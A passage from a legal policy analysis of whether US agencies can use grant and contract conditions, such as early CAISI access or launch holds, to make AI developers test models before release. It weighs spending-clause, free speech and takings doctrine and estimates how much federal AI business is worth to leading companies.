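The ban on coercion protects states because Congress may not order a state to pass a law or run a federal program, and a threat the state couldn't resist would have the same effect. Developers don't have this independence, since Congress could regulate them directly. A developer therefore can't use *NFIB* to escape a testing condition, however large the grant.

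The rule on clear notice is more useful to companies. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Court treated the funding conditions on a private physical therapy business like the terms of a contract. It held that the business was not liable for a patient's emotional distress, because a recipient of federal money would not have expected that kind of liability. A developer could likewise object if an agency read a testing duty into a vague promise to "use AI responsibly".

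An independent constitutional bar can defeat a program even when Congress wrote the terms. *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* (Tribble, 2026) describes a ruling that using race as a factor in awarding certain internet grants was unconstitutional. For developers, the most likely bar is the First Amendment, which limits what the government can make grantees say.

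### Who may write the condition

Congress wrote the conditions in *Pennhurst*, *Dole* and *NFIB*. An agency that adds a condition of its own also needs authority from Congress. This limit protects companies as well as states, because it depends on the agency's power rather than on who receives the money.

The most important recent decision is the Ninth Circuit's *County of King v. Turner*, issued on 25 August 2026. In early 2025 the departments of Housing and Transportation added conditions to grants they had already awarded, or conditionally awarded, to 31 cities, counties and local agencies. To keep billions of dollars, the recipients had to certify that none of their programs broke antidiscrimination law. Recipients of homelessness grants also had to promise, among other things, not to use the money to promote "gender ideology". Judge Margaret McKeown summed up the agencies' position as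 "the President made us do this" and held that most of the conditions probably exceeded the agencies' authority.

Congress had let the Housing Department set further conditions to run the homelessness program in an "effective and efficient manner", wording much like that of the Procurement Act. The court held that this authority did not cover limits on the ideas a funded program promotes. It accepted the antidiscrimination certificate for programs that receive federal money but not for a recipient's other programs. It also found no legal basis for requiring recipients to agree in advance that compliance was "material" under the False Claims Act, a requirement that agencies have used in contracts.

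Judge Patrick Bumatay agreed about narrowing the certificate but would have upheld the other conditions. The ruling is preliminary, so the government could still win at trial. Law360's *King County et al v. Turner et al* reports that in January 2026 the trial judge extended her block to more plaintiffs in a dispute over more than $12 billion in grants.

A federal court in Rhode Island had reached a similar result in November 2025, after the Transportation Department tried to require every grant recipient to help enforce immigration law. The court found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025).

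Recipients have had less success in stopping terminations. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the National Institutes of Health terminate about $783 million in research grants, reasoning that claims over terminated grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to restore a grant. A developer might therefore do better to challenge a testing condition before the agency terminates its award for noncompliance.

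Companies may also prefer not to sue. In 2023 the Commerce Department told chipmakers seeking more than $150 million in CHIPS Act funding to plan child care for their workers. The act required investment in workers and communities but did not mention child care, and major chipmakers still accepted the funding.

### Broadband money and state AI laws

The Trump administration has already tried to use grant conditions to discourage states from regulating AI. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days from 11 December 2025 to identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". He also told all agencies to consider whether they could make discretionary grants depend on a state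 having no such law or agreeing not to enforce it during the grant.

The AI condition concerns money left over from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program. After NTIA relaxed the rules to make construction cheaper, it expected $21 billion to remain, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

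Congress had considered a similar condition in June 2025. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, complained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that the proposal attached the condition to all $42 billion. Bullock reads the final drafts as affecting only states that accepted part of an additional $500 million. The Senate removed the provision, which would have largely settled the question of authority if Congress had passed it.

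Without such a law, NTIA has to find its authority in the 2021 statute, which never mentions AI. Congress divided the money among the states by a formula and required NTIA to use the same formula to redistribute what states leave unused. NTIA may approve a state's plan only if the proposed spending is in "the public interest" and serves the statute's purposes. The administration seems to reason that AI applications increase demand for fast internet, so laws that burden AI make the new networks less valuable.

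That theory reads the statute too broadly, as *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) argues. NTIA's approval power covers how a state would spend the grant, and a state's AI laws are not part of its spending plan. By the same logic, NTIA could withhold broadband money from states that regulate cryptocurrency. McGrail works for the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which has an interest in such laws surviving, but the argument follows the statute's text closely. If a court found the text ambiguous, the *Pennhurst* rule would still favor the states.

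Coercion would be a weaker objection. McGrail estimates that even the most exposed states would lose only 2% to 3% of a year's spending. On this estimate, West Virginia would have a one-time loss of about $570 million, or 2.8% of its $20.4 billion budget. Bullock thinks the condition is arguably coercive, but these sums are much closer to those in *Dole* than to those in *NFIB*.

The states' greatest difficulty may be getting a court to decide the matter. The BEAD statute exempts NTIA from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that the local governments used successfully in *County of King*. It also requires challenges to be brought in the federal trial court in Washington, DC, which must uphold NTIA's decisions unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could argue that a decision outside NTIA's powers is not a decision under the statute, but courts rarely accept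 that argument. Bullock still thinks the states have at least a decent chance of winning, but cautions that no one knows for sure.

No court has ruled on the AI condition yet, because NTIA has been slow to write it. The guidance was due in March 2026. In June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised it for the summer, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). A notice on 3 September covered only new construction and left other uses of the money for later. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the guidance at the end of September.

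The threat to funding worked in Louisiana without any guidance. Two legislators withdrew AI bills after hearing that the administration opposed them and that the state's broadband money was at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). One bill would have regulated insurers' use of AI, and the other would have made employers disclose their use of AI automation. "Our rural parishes need broadband," said Vincent Cox, the Republican who withdrew the second bill. But by June, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

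In a separate dispute over the same program, California accepted $1.4 billion for broadband construction in November 2026 but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favoring some traffic. Dayen's *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (2026) had warned that accepting the grant would prevent the state from enforcing its internet rules for 14 years. California reserved its right to challenge the conditions, while NTIA maintains that the award terms control, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). A developer could also try accepting a grant while reserving the right to challenge a testing condition, but it would risk having to repay the grant if it lost.

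### Example: computing time for a developer

Suppose the Energy Department gives a developer 10 million hours on a national laboratory's AI chips, worth $25 million at $2.50 an hour. In return, the developer must give CAISI the resulting model 30 days before commercial release. This condition is much more closely tied to the support than the example clause is to a chatbot purchase, because the government helped pay for the model that CAISI tests.

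The department would still need a statute that lets it attach the condition. Its case would be good if Congress had funded the program to study powerful AI models, and weaker if the program was for designing batteries. It should also announce the condition before companies apply, since the agencies in *County of King* ran into legal trouble partly because they changed the terms after making awards.

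The condition would need to define which models it covers. The government might supply 10 million of the 100 million computing hours a developer uses, and the developer might use those hours for early experiments and train the final version elsewhere. The department could apply the condition to any model that benefited from the hours, but a condition on everything the developer makes would be harder to defend. The Ninth Circuit's objection to a certificate covering unfunded programs suggests this, although the court was interpreting a particular civil rights law.

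Enforcement is difficult because the developer will probably have used all the hours by the time the model is ready. If the developer then skips the test, the department can demand repayment and refuse further support. Under a hold version of the condition, a developer that expected to earn more than $25 million from an earlier launch might repay the grant rather than wait. The department could reduce this risk by withholding 2 million hours until CAISI had received the model or finished its tests.

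Above all, a leading developer doesn't need the grant if it can rent the same chips from a cloud company. The offer would appeal more to a university or a small startup, but their models are less likely to worry officials.

### Example: states that buy only tested models

Congress could also use the states' purchasing to encourage testing. For example, it could offer them $500 million to modernize their benefits offices, on the condition that they use the money only for language models that CAISI tested before release. A state with a $20 billion budget might receive $10 million, or 0.05% of its budget.

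The condition would easily pass the *Dole* tests. It serves a public purpose by making public services safer, and Congress can write it plainly. It concerns the products that the grant pays for, so it would probably have satisfied even O'Connor. States have no constitutional right to buy untested software with federal money, and a state can turn down $10 million without much harm.

A broader condition would be more doubtful. If a state had to apply the rule to every model it buys, including those for its universities and highway department, the link to benefits offices would be weaker, though perhaps no weaker than the link between the drinking age and highway funding. If Congress made Medicaid money depend on the rule, the condition would probably fail under *NFIB*. If an agency added the rule to existing grants without a statute, states could cite *County of King* against it.

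States would also need to know which models qualify. CAISI was told in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, so someone would have to keep at least a public list of tested models. Models already on sale without an early test could never qualify, and in the first year a state might find few qualifying models to buy.

This approach puts no legal duty on developers. A developer that skips the test loses state customers, and a state that buys its model anyway risks losing its grant. Congress could create a mild form of the hold version by limiting grant money to models whose developers waited for CAISI to finish testing before launching them. Developers would remain free to launch early, and the government would not have to enforce a promise about the launch date.

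A state could adopt the same purchasing rule without federal money. In Executive Order 14365, Trump told his advisers not to propose that Congress override state laws on a state's own purchase and use of AI. But that exception applies only to the proposal to Congress, not to the section on broadband money, so a state law requiring early testing could still be listed as "onerous".

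## Constitutional limits on trading rights for federal business

A state can defeat a funding condition by showing that Congress coerced it, but a developer that objects to a testing term has to show instead that the term makes it give up a right of its own. For pre-release testing, the rights most likely to matter are free speech and property, which includes trade secrets.

### When an offer becomes a penalty

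Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not withhold a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right. Lawyers usually take the rule from the Supreme Court's *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972). Robert Sindermann taught at Odessa Junior College in Texas on one-year contracts. As president of a state teachers' association, he left his classes several times to testify before the legislature, and he publicly disagreed with the college's regents. After four years, the regents did not renew his contract.

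Sindermann had no right to another year's work. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not defeat his claim, because a government body may refuse a benefit for many reasons but not "on a basis that infringes his constitutionally protected interests". The case went back to a lower court, which had to determine why the regents had let him go.

Sindermann said the college had punished him for things he had already said, whereas a developer reading a solicitation knows the terms beforehand and can decline to bid. It is therefore hard to see what the developer has lost. But if the freedom to refuse were enough to make a condition constitutional, the government could buy any right from anyone who needed its money.

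What a developer loses by refusing a condition depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose the benefits agency would pay $2 million for a chatbot on ordinary terms, and offers another $100,000 for early access to the developer's next model. A developer that refuses still makes the $2 million sale, so the extra money is only an offer. If the agency makes the whole $2 million depend on early access, a developer that refuses loses a sale it would otherwise have made, which looks like a penalty. But perhaps the agency only ever wanted a supplier that allows testing, in which case there was no ordinary sale to lose. A judge can't easily tell which is true, because the agency writes the solicitation and can always claim that it wanted both the chatbot and the early access.

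### Conditions inside and outside the program

In cases about funding and speech, courts have mostly avoided this puzzle by looking at what the condition covers. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred family planning clinics from using federal grants for abortion counseling or referrals. The Court reasoned that the government had "merely chosen to fund one activity to the exclusion of another". A clinic could still discuss abortion in a separate project funded with other money.

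Congress went further in a 2003 law that committed $15 billion to fighting AIDS abroad. Groups that took the money had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* recounts that six justices struck down this requirement, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts. A group could not profess the policy in its funded work and contradict it elsewhere, so the condition also governed what the group said with its own money. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2013) explained that, under the ruling, Congress may specify the activities it wants to pay for but may not use the funding to regulate speech outside the program. A recipient that dislikes a limit on the funded work can normally only decline the money.

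Roberts admitted that the line is not always clear, since officials can define a program broadly enough to include almost any condition. But he reasoned that the First Amendment would mean little if officials could avoid it by rewording a program's definition.

The benefits agency can constitutionally require testing of the chatbot it is buying, because it is specifying the product. The access version of the example clause is a harder case, because it again depends on whether the next model will replace the one the agency is buying.

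The hold version reaches well outside the program, because it controls when a hospital or a bank can use a model that no federal money pays for. Defining the agency's program as buying only from developers that release models safely would be the kind of redefinition Roberts warned about. Unlike the clinics in *Rust*, the developer can't avoid the condition by using a separate business with private money, because a hold that allowed this would not delay the model's release.

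The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) made a similar argument in the Anthropic case, relying on *Alliance for Open Society* to object to conditions that reach beyond a contract. But that argument applies only when a condition burdens a constitutional right outside the contract. A term that delays the sale of a truck does not restrict speech, though it may be unwise or exceed the agency's authority.

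### Is a model speech?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment covers a language model, and the answer may differ for the model's source code, its weights and the text it produces. Engineers write source code that other engineers can read. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a license before publishing encryption code, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Training produces the weights, which people can't read in any ordinary sense.

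Developers' best argument is that the text their models produce is protected speech. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), the think tank TechFreedom argues that one of the first judges to consider the matter defied both law and logic by writing that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have "a clear claim" to count as pure speech because of how developers make them and what they are made of. Restrictions would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law, though the essay accepts that some regulation would pass. In the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), civil liberties groups argue that developers' design choices and safeguards are also protected speech.

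Peter Salib, a law professor, replies that speech needs a protected speaker, but a chatbot has no constitutional rights and its developer doesn't know what it will tell a particular user. The case for protecting model weights as speech is weaker still. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. The Third Circuit moved in this direction in February 2026, in a case about files for 3D-printed guns. It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, and that judges must look at each file in context.

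Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and protects its text output as something a person makes with a tool.

Salib still accepts some limits on the government, because the First Amendment also applies, less strictly, to rules about the things people use to speak and listen, such as loudspeakers. That comparison is probably the most useful one for the example clause, because it works even if nobody counts as the speaker. The Supreme Court let New York City control the volume at a park bandshell in 1989. But in 1948 it struck down a city ordinance that banned public use of loudspeakers without the police chief's permission, because nothing limited the chief's discretion. A hold that lasts until CAISI is satisfied looks more like that permission requirement than a volume limit.

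### A hold as a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a rule that requires people to get official permission before speaking, and courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterward. Adam Thierer suggests, according to Encode, that government oversight of model releases could amount to a prior restraint. Mark and Scher conclude that restricting the release of an open model, or access to a closed one, would be an administrative prior restraint. Their agreement with Thierer carries more weight because they want the law to constrain dangerous AI, and this conclusion makes that harder.

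Some systems of prior review are lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a theater owner challenged a law requiring him to submit films to a state board before showing them. The Court said that such a board must decide within a short, fixed time, a judge must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the censor must prove its case. The hold version includes none of these protections. A version with automatic release after 14 days and a quick hearing for any extension would be much easier to defend.

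The government could reply that hacking ability has nothing to do with ideas. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago did not need the *Freedman* protections for large-event permits in its parks, because officials didn't judge what people would say there. This reply works only if the tests stay technical. GSA's clause also allows assessments for "unsolicited ideological content", and if a release could wait on those results, officials would be judging what the model tells people.

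The government's security interest is strongest before a model is released. Forrest (2026) points out in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that action taken after release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models. This supports a short delay, but it doesn't explain why the delay should apply only to companies that sell to the government.

The government could also argue from contract law. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised in his employment agreement to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review before publishing it, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced the promise and gave the government his profits, even though the government accepted for purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. A promise to wait for official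 review can therefore be binding even when the product is plainly speech. A developer that had to hand over the profits of an early launch would also have much less reason to break such a promise than one that owed ordinary damages. But a court could easily refuse to extend the case to AI developers, because Snepp had learned the agency's secrets in a position of trust, while a developer builds its model itself and may know more about it than the government does.

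The closest example of a real hold is the Commerce Department's use of export controls, rather than procurement, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, export control rules contain an exception for widely disseminated software, and separate sanctions law exempts "informational materials". Both exceptions reflect First Amendment values. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models qualify as informational materials. A developer fighting a contractual hold couldn't use either exception directly, because the hold would not rest on those laws.

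### What early access makes a developer say

The access version doesn't stop anyone from speaking, so a developer's First Amendment challenge would have to rest on what it must provide. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a website designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because the sites would have been her own expression. Law professor Michael Dorf wrote in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) that refusing a contract term is not speech in itself, but that a demand for custom-made expression might raise a compelled-speech claim. Özden, in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (2026), thinks Anthropic probably had such a claim against the Department of Defense.

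The developer creates nothing new if CAISI asks for the model exactly as the developer plans to sell it. But if CAISI asks for a version with reduced safeguards, the developer may have to train a model to answer requests that the developer thinks no model should answer. The compelled-speech argument is still fairly weak in that case, because only a few testers see the answers, they know why the model gives them, and developers already supply such versions voluntarily. The clause could also let the developer choose how to reduce the safeguards.

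A demand for written reports raises the more ordinary problem of compelled speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and treats California as an early test. Those laws bind companies whether or not they want a government contract. The government is in a stronger constitutional position when it asks its own suppliers for test records, especially if the records stay confidential.

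### Punishing a contractor for its views

A developer's statements about government testing are speech, even if its model is not. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and publicly criticized its commissioners until they ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation, and that judges must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. In a companion case about a towing company, the Court refused to give contractors less protection than employees, because officials could then avoid liability by relabeling jobs.

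*Umbehr* concerned an existing contract, and the Court left open whether a new bidder could bring the same claim. A developer that has never sold to the government therefore has a less certain claim than one that loses an existing contract.

The reason for a decision is usually the hardest thing to prove, and the two courts in the Anthropic dispute disagreed about it. The D.C. Circuit majority, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), accepted that the company's advocacy was protected. But it reasoned that the Department of Defense had known Anthropic's views for years, had given it a contract anyway, and acted only when the company refused a term. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that Anthropic's limits on use were just as old as its views. It found nothing in the record about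 distrust of Anthropic or a supply-chain risk until after the negotiations had become public.

The California court also held that the balancing test from *Umbehr* applies only when the government acts as a customer, such as by ending a contract or choosing another bidder. When officials bar a company from all federal work or tell others to boycott it, they are using sovereign power and do not get the leeway that test allows.

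Under the example clause, an agency can therefore reject a bidder for refusing early access, even if the bidder has just published an essay calling the tests useless, as long as the agency would also have rejected a company that had said nothing. The developer has a much better case if the agency then drops it from a contract with no testing term, or if an official complains about the essay in an email.

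### Informal pressure

Officials may prefer to pressure companies informally rather than through contract terms. After a school shooting, New York insurance regulator Maria Vullo pressed insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that the NRA had a valid First Amendment claim if its allegations were true, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* explains. An official may criticize a group but may not force others to cut it off because of its views. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) draws the line between convincing and coercing. Judges consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the message mentioned bad consequences, and whether the listener took it as a threat.

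*Vullo* would apply most clearly if an official told a cloud company to drop a developer because the developer had lobbied against testing. It applies less clearly to a request to delay a launch. When OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two signs of coercion were present: officials had power over the company, and they had just used export controls against a rival. But the NRA alleged that Vullo wanted to silence its advocacy, so a developer would have to show that releasing a model is speech, or that officials wanted the delay because of something it had said.

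Such a right may also offer little remedy. The Second Circuit dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025 because the law at the time was not clear enough for Vullo to have known that her conduct was unlawful. A developer that needs to launch next week would want an injunction, but to get one it would have to sue the officials whose goodwill it needs.

### Trade secrets and Monsanto

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto argued that the government had taken its research. To sell a pesticide, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit health and safety data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, and it objected when the EPA gained the power to publish some of the data and to use them in judging rivals'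 products.

The Court agreed that trade secrets are property, and then looked at what Monsanto had known each time it submitted data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about how the EPA could use or disclose the data | No taking |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | A promise of confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Possibly a taking |
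| From 1 October 1978 | Notice that the EPA could use and disclose some of the data | No taking |

The Court wrote that a company "can hardly" complain of a taking if it knows the conditions and submits its data in return for an economic advantage, so long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data, because she thought publishing them would be a taking. She wanted a lower court to examine separately what Monsanto had expected about the EPA's internal use of them.

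The Court later limited this reasoning. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), officials had demanded 47% of some growers' raisins in one season under a program to support prices, and argued that growers accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. Roberts answered that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can hold for ransom. A court might say the same of a general law that made every developer hand over trade secrets before selling a model. A contract term is less open to this objection than a regulation, because a federal contract is a benefit and a developer that declines it can still sell to everyone else, which Monsanto could not do without its registration.

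### Weights, answers and unreleased abilities

The access version does not require the developer to hand over its weights. If the developer chooses to install a copy on a government network, *Monsanto* probably covers this, since the developer knows what it is providing and why. *Monsanto* doesn't cover an official who later gives the copy to another agency for a different purpose. The copy would then be more like the data Monsanto submitted in the 1970s under a promise of confidentiality.

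Test access gives the government a model's answers, which are a less familiar kind of material than a data file. CAISI owns its questions, but the answers may reveal how the developer trained the model, and a large enough set could help someone train a competing one. A term that lets the government "test" the model without saying what happens to the answers would leave both sides unsure what the developer had agreed to.

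Information about an unreleased model's capabilities is valuable for a short time. If a rival hears three weeks before the launch that the model doubles the best score on a hacking test, the rival can move up its own launch or change its prices. A month later, the same fact may be on the developer's website. Trade secret law can protect the information while it remains secret, but the developer would struggle to put a figure on the harm, and compensation would come long after the launch. Yet compensation is the usual remedy. The Court refused to stop the EPA from using Monsanto's data and told the company to seek payment instead.

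Strictly, the government doesn't need to promise confidentiality to avoid a taking. If the contract warned that CAISI might publish everything, a developer that signed it would have little to complain about. But few developers would sign, and it is hard to see how publishing a model's secrets would serve a test of its dangers. A careful clause would therefore:

- limit the use of the model and its answers to named tests, and forbid training another model on them;
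- keep the weights on the developer's machines, or require the government to delete its copy by a fixed date;
- name the agencies that may see the results, and bar staff who work on them from advising a competitor for a period;
- give the developer notice before any disclosure, except in an emergency.

The clause should also expressly promise confidentiality. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that agencies can withhold business information from public records requests if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority. An express promise would reassure the developer and bind the government, since an agency that broke it might have to pay for a taking.

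The hold version takes no more secrets than the access version, but it delays the income from a finished product. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A frontier model loses value faster than land, so a developer would have a fair argument that a hold of 32 months, or even six, would destroy most of the model's value. But a developer that had agreed to the hold in a contract would probably have to argue about what the contract allowed rather than claim a taking.

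A company that consents by contract to officials examining its model will also struggle to argue that the examination is an unreasonable search.

### The two versions against each doctrine

| Doctrine | Version | Strongest argument for the government | Strongest argument for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstitutional conditions | Access | The next model may replace the one the agency is buying | The agency has not ordered the next model |
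| Unconstitutional conditions | Hold | The developer can decline the contract | The term controls releases that no federal money pays for |
| Free speech | Access | A confidential test stops nobody from speaking | The developer may have to create a version it objects to |
| Free speech | Hold | Hacking ability is not an idea, and the developer promised to wait | It is a prior restraint with no deadline and no judge |
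| Retaliation and pressure | Access | The agency would have rejected any bidder that refused the test | Officials acted because the developer criticized them |
| Retaliation and pressure | Hold | Officials may ask for a delay and explain why | A request backed by a threat is coercion |
| Taking of property | Access | The developer knew the terms when it gave access | Officials used or disclosed more than the terms allowed |
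| Taking of property | Hold | The developer agreed to the delay in return for a contract | An open-ended delay can destroy the value of a new model |

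## How much federal business is worth to an AI company

A developer that dislikes a testing term can turn down the contract without needing a constitutional argument against the term. Whether it does depends largely on money. For the leading developers, federal sales are now small next to their other sales, so a single contract gives the government little power over when they release a model. Officials have more influence when a company fears losing much more than the contract if it refuses.

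### The choice as a sum

A company that cares only about profit accepts a testing condition when

F + C + S > T + D + I

| Term | Meaning | How well can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| F: federal business | Profit the company loses if the government stops buying | Partly; award ceilings are public, but profit margins usually aren't |
| C: customers who follow | Profit from private customers who copy the government's choice | Poorly; customers rarely explain why they buy |
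| S: sanctions avoided | The chance of a sanction, multiplied by the profit it would destroy | Companies can estimate the loss but can only guess the chance |
| T: testing | Staff time, computing and any special version of the model | Well, by the company itself |
| D: delay | Profit lost because the model launches later | Only with assumptions about what the model would have earned |
| I: disclosure | The chance of a leak, multiplied by the harm | Hardly at all |

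The sum should include only amounts that depend on whether the company signs. A developer that already gives CAISI early access under a voluntary agreement bears most of T and I even without the contract. If it also finishes its models at least 30 days before launch, the access version of the example clause adds almost no cost, and even a small contract is worth signing.

The sum leaves out motives other than profit, which can be strong. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its planned sale of shares, says that the company must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. The founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The founders could accept a test that loses money, or refuse a profitable contract as they did in February 2026.

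### What the Department of Defense pays

In July 2025, the Department of Defense's AI office announced the best-known federal awards to frontier developers, which are agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The department may spend up to $200 million on each agreement but has not committed to spending that much. The agreements run for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025), so each is worth at most about $100 million a year on average.

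The department gets information as well as software for this money. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Under all four agreements, the department and the developers share information with each other. The developers also agreed to "risk forecasting", which, according to contract language quoted by the AI Now Institute, included helping the department understand the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, doubts that developers are as skilled at forecasting as the contracts imply.

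This is the closest thing to the example clause that the government is known to have bought from these companies. It covers models the department has not ordered, and it is part of the paid work. But a developer's forecast is much weaker than a test, because the developer chooses what to mention and nobody outside the company has to examine the model.

In May 2026 the department announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (GovWin IQ, *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*, 2026). The department also runs GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that it planned to open to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The platform started with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent,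 *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Access to that many users may be worth more to a developer than the first payments, because people who learn one chatbot at work tend to keep using it.

### Chatbots for a dollar

Civilian agencies have paid much less. In August 2025 GSA signed government-wide deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under OneGov, its program for negotiating software prices centrally. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 per agency for a year. Google charged 47 cents, and in September xAI set a price of 42 cents for 18 months.

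If all 441 federal agencies had taken OpenAI's offer, the company would have received $441. Running the chatbots costs far more than that, so the developers were accepting a loss to get agencies using their products, in the hope of charging higher prices later. This makes F hard to estimate from current contracts. If an agency dropped a company that sells to it at a loss, the company would lose no profit this year, but it would lose the future sales that the low price was meant to win.

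The low prices also make it harder for the government to enforce its conditions. An agency that pays $1 can't do much by withholding payment, and a court would struggle to see $1 as payment for a month's control over a product launch. The government will have more leverage when these deals expire and agencies have to pay more to keep the service. GSA is already moving in that direction. GovWin IQ reports that 15 agencies were using GSA's USAi platform as a free pilot and that GSA planned to charge for it from the 2027 fiscal year.

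### All federal AI spending

Some published figures are much larger. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* analyzed contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, which draws on the same data, reports that between 2024 and 2026 the money agencies had committed rose from $675 million to $7.2 billion, and the potential value of the contracts rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion.

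The potential value includes every option and ceiling, and agencies had committed only about 8% of it. The contracts also run for several years and cover many kinds of AI, from image analysis to consulting, so most of the money will never reach a frontier developer. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Morrow, 2026) quotes Gregory Dawson, one of the analysts, who described the government as still experimenting, with larger developments likely if its smaller contracts produce useful lessons.

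Other totals measure different kinds of federal AI funding. According to GAO, Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI efforts across the government. GovWin IQ puts federal AI research funding at $1.8 billion for fiscal year 2026, down from $2.3 billion the year before. Adding these sums to the contract figures could count some dollars twice.

The Department of Defense accounts for about $90 billion, or 98%, of the potential value, according to Brookings, and only 28 of the 441 agencies had AI contracts. If every civilian agency adopted the example clause and the Department of Defense did not, the clause would cover about 2% of the potential spending, a limitation GSA's AI clause already has.

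### Federal sales against company revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day. The $200 million ceiling of a two-year defense award is roughly one day's revenue. The $7.2 billion that agencies had committed to all AI suppliers equals 39 days of Anthropic's revenue.

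A defense award is also small relative to OpenAI's revenue. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) passed $65 billion in August and was more than 50% above OpenAI's. This puts OpenAI at roughly $43 billion a year, or $118 million a day, so an award is worth less than two days of its sales. For Google's parent, Alphabet, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025, an award is worth less than five hours of sales.

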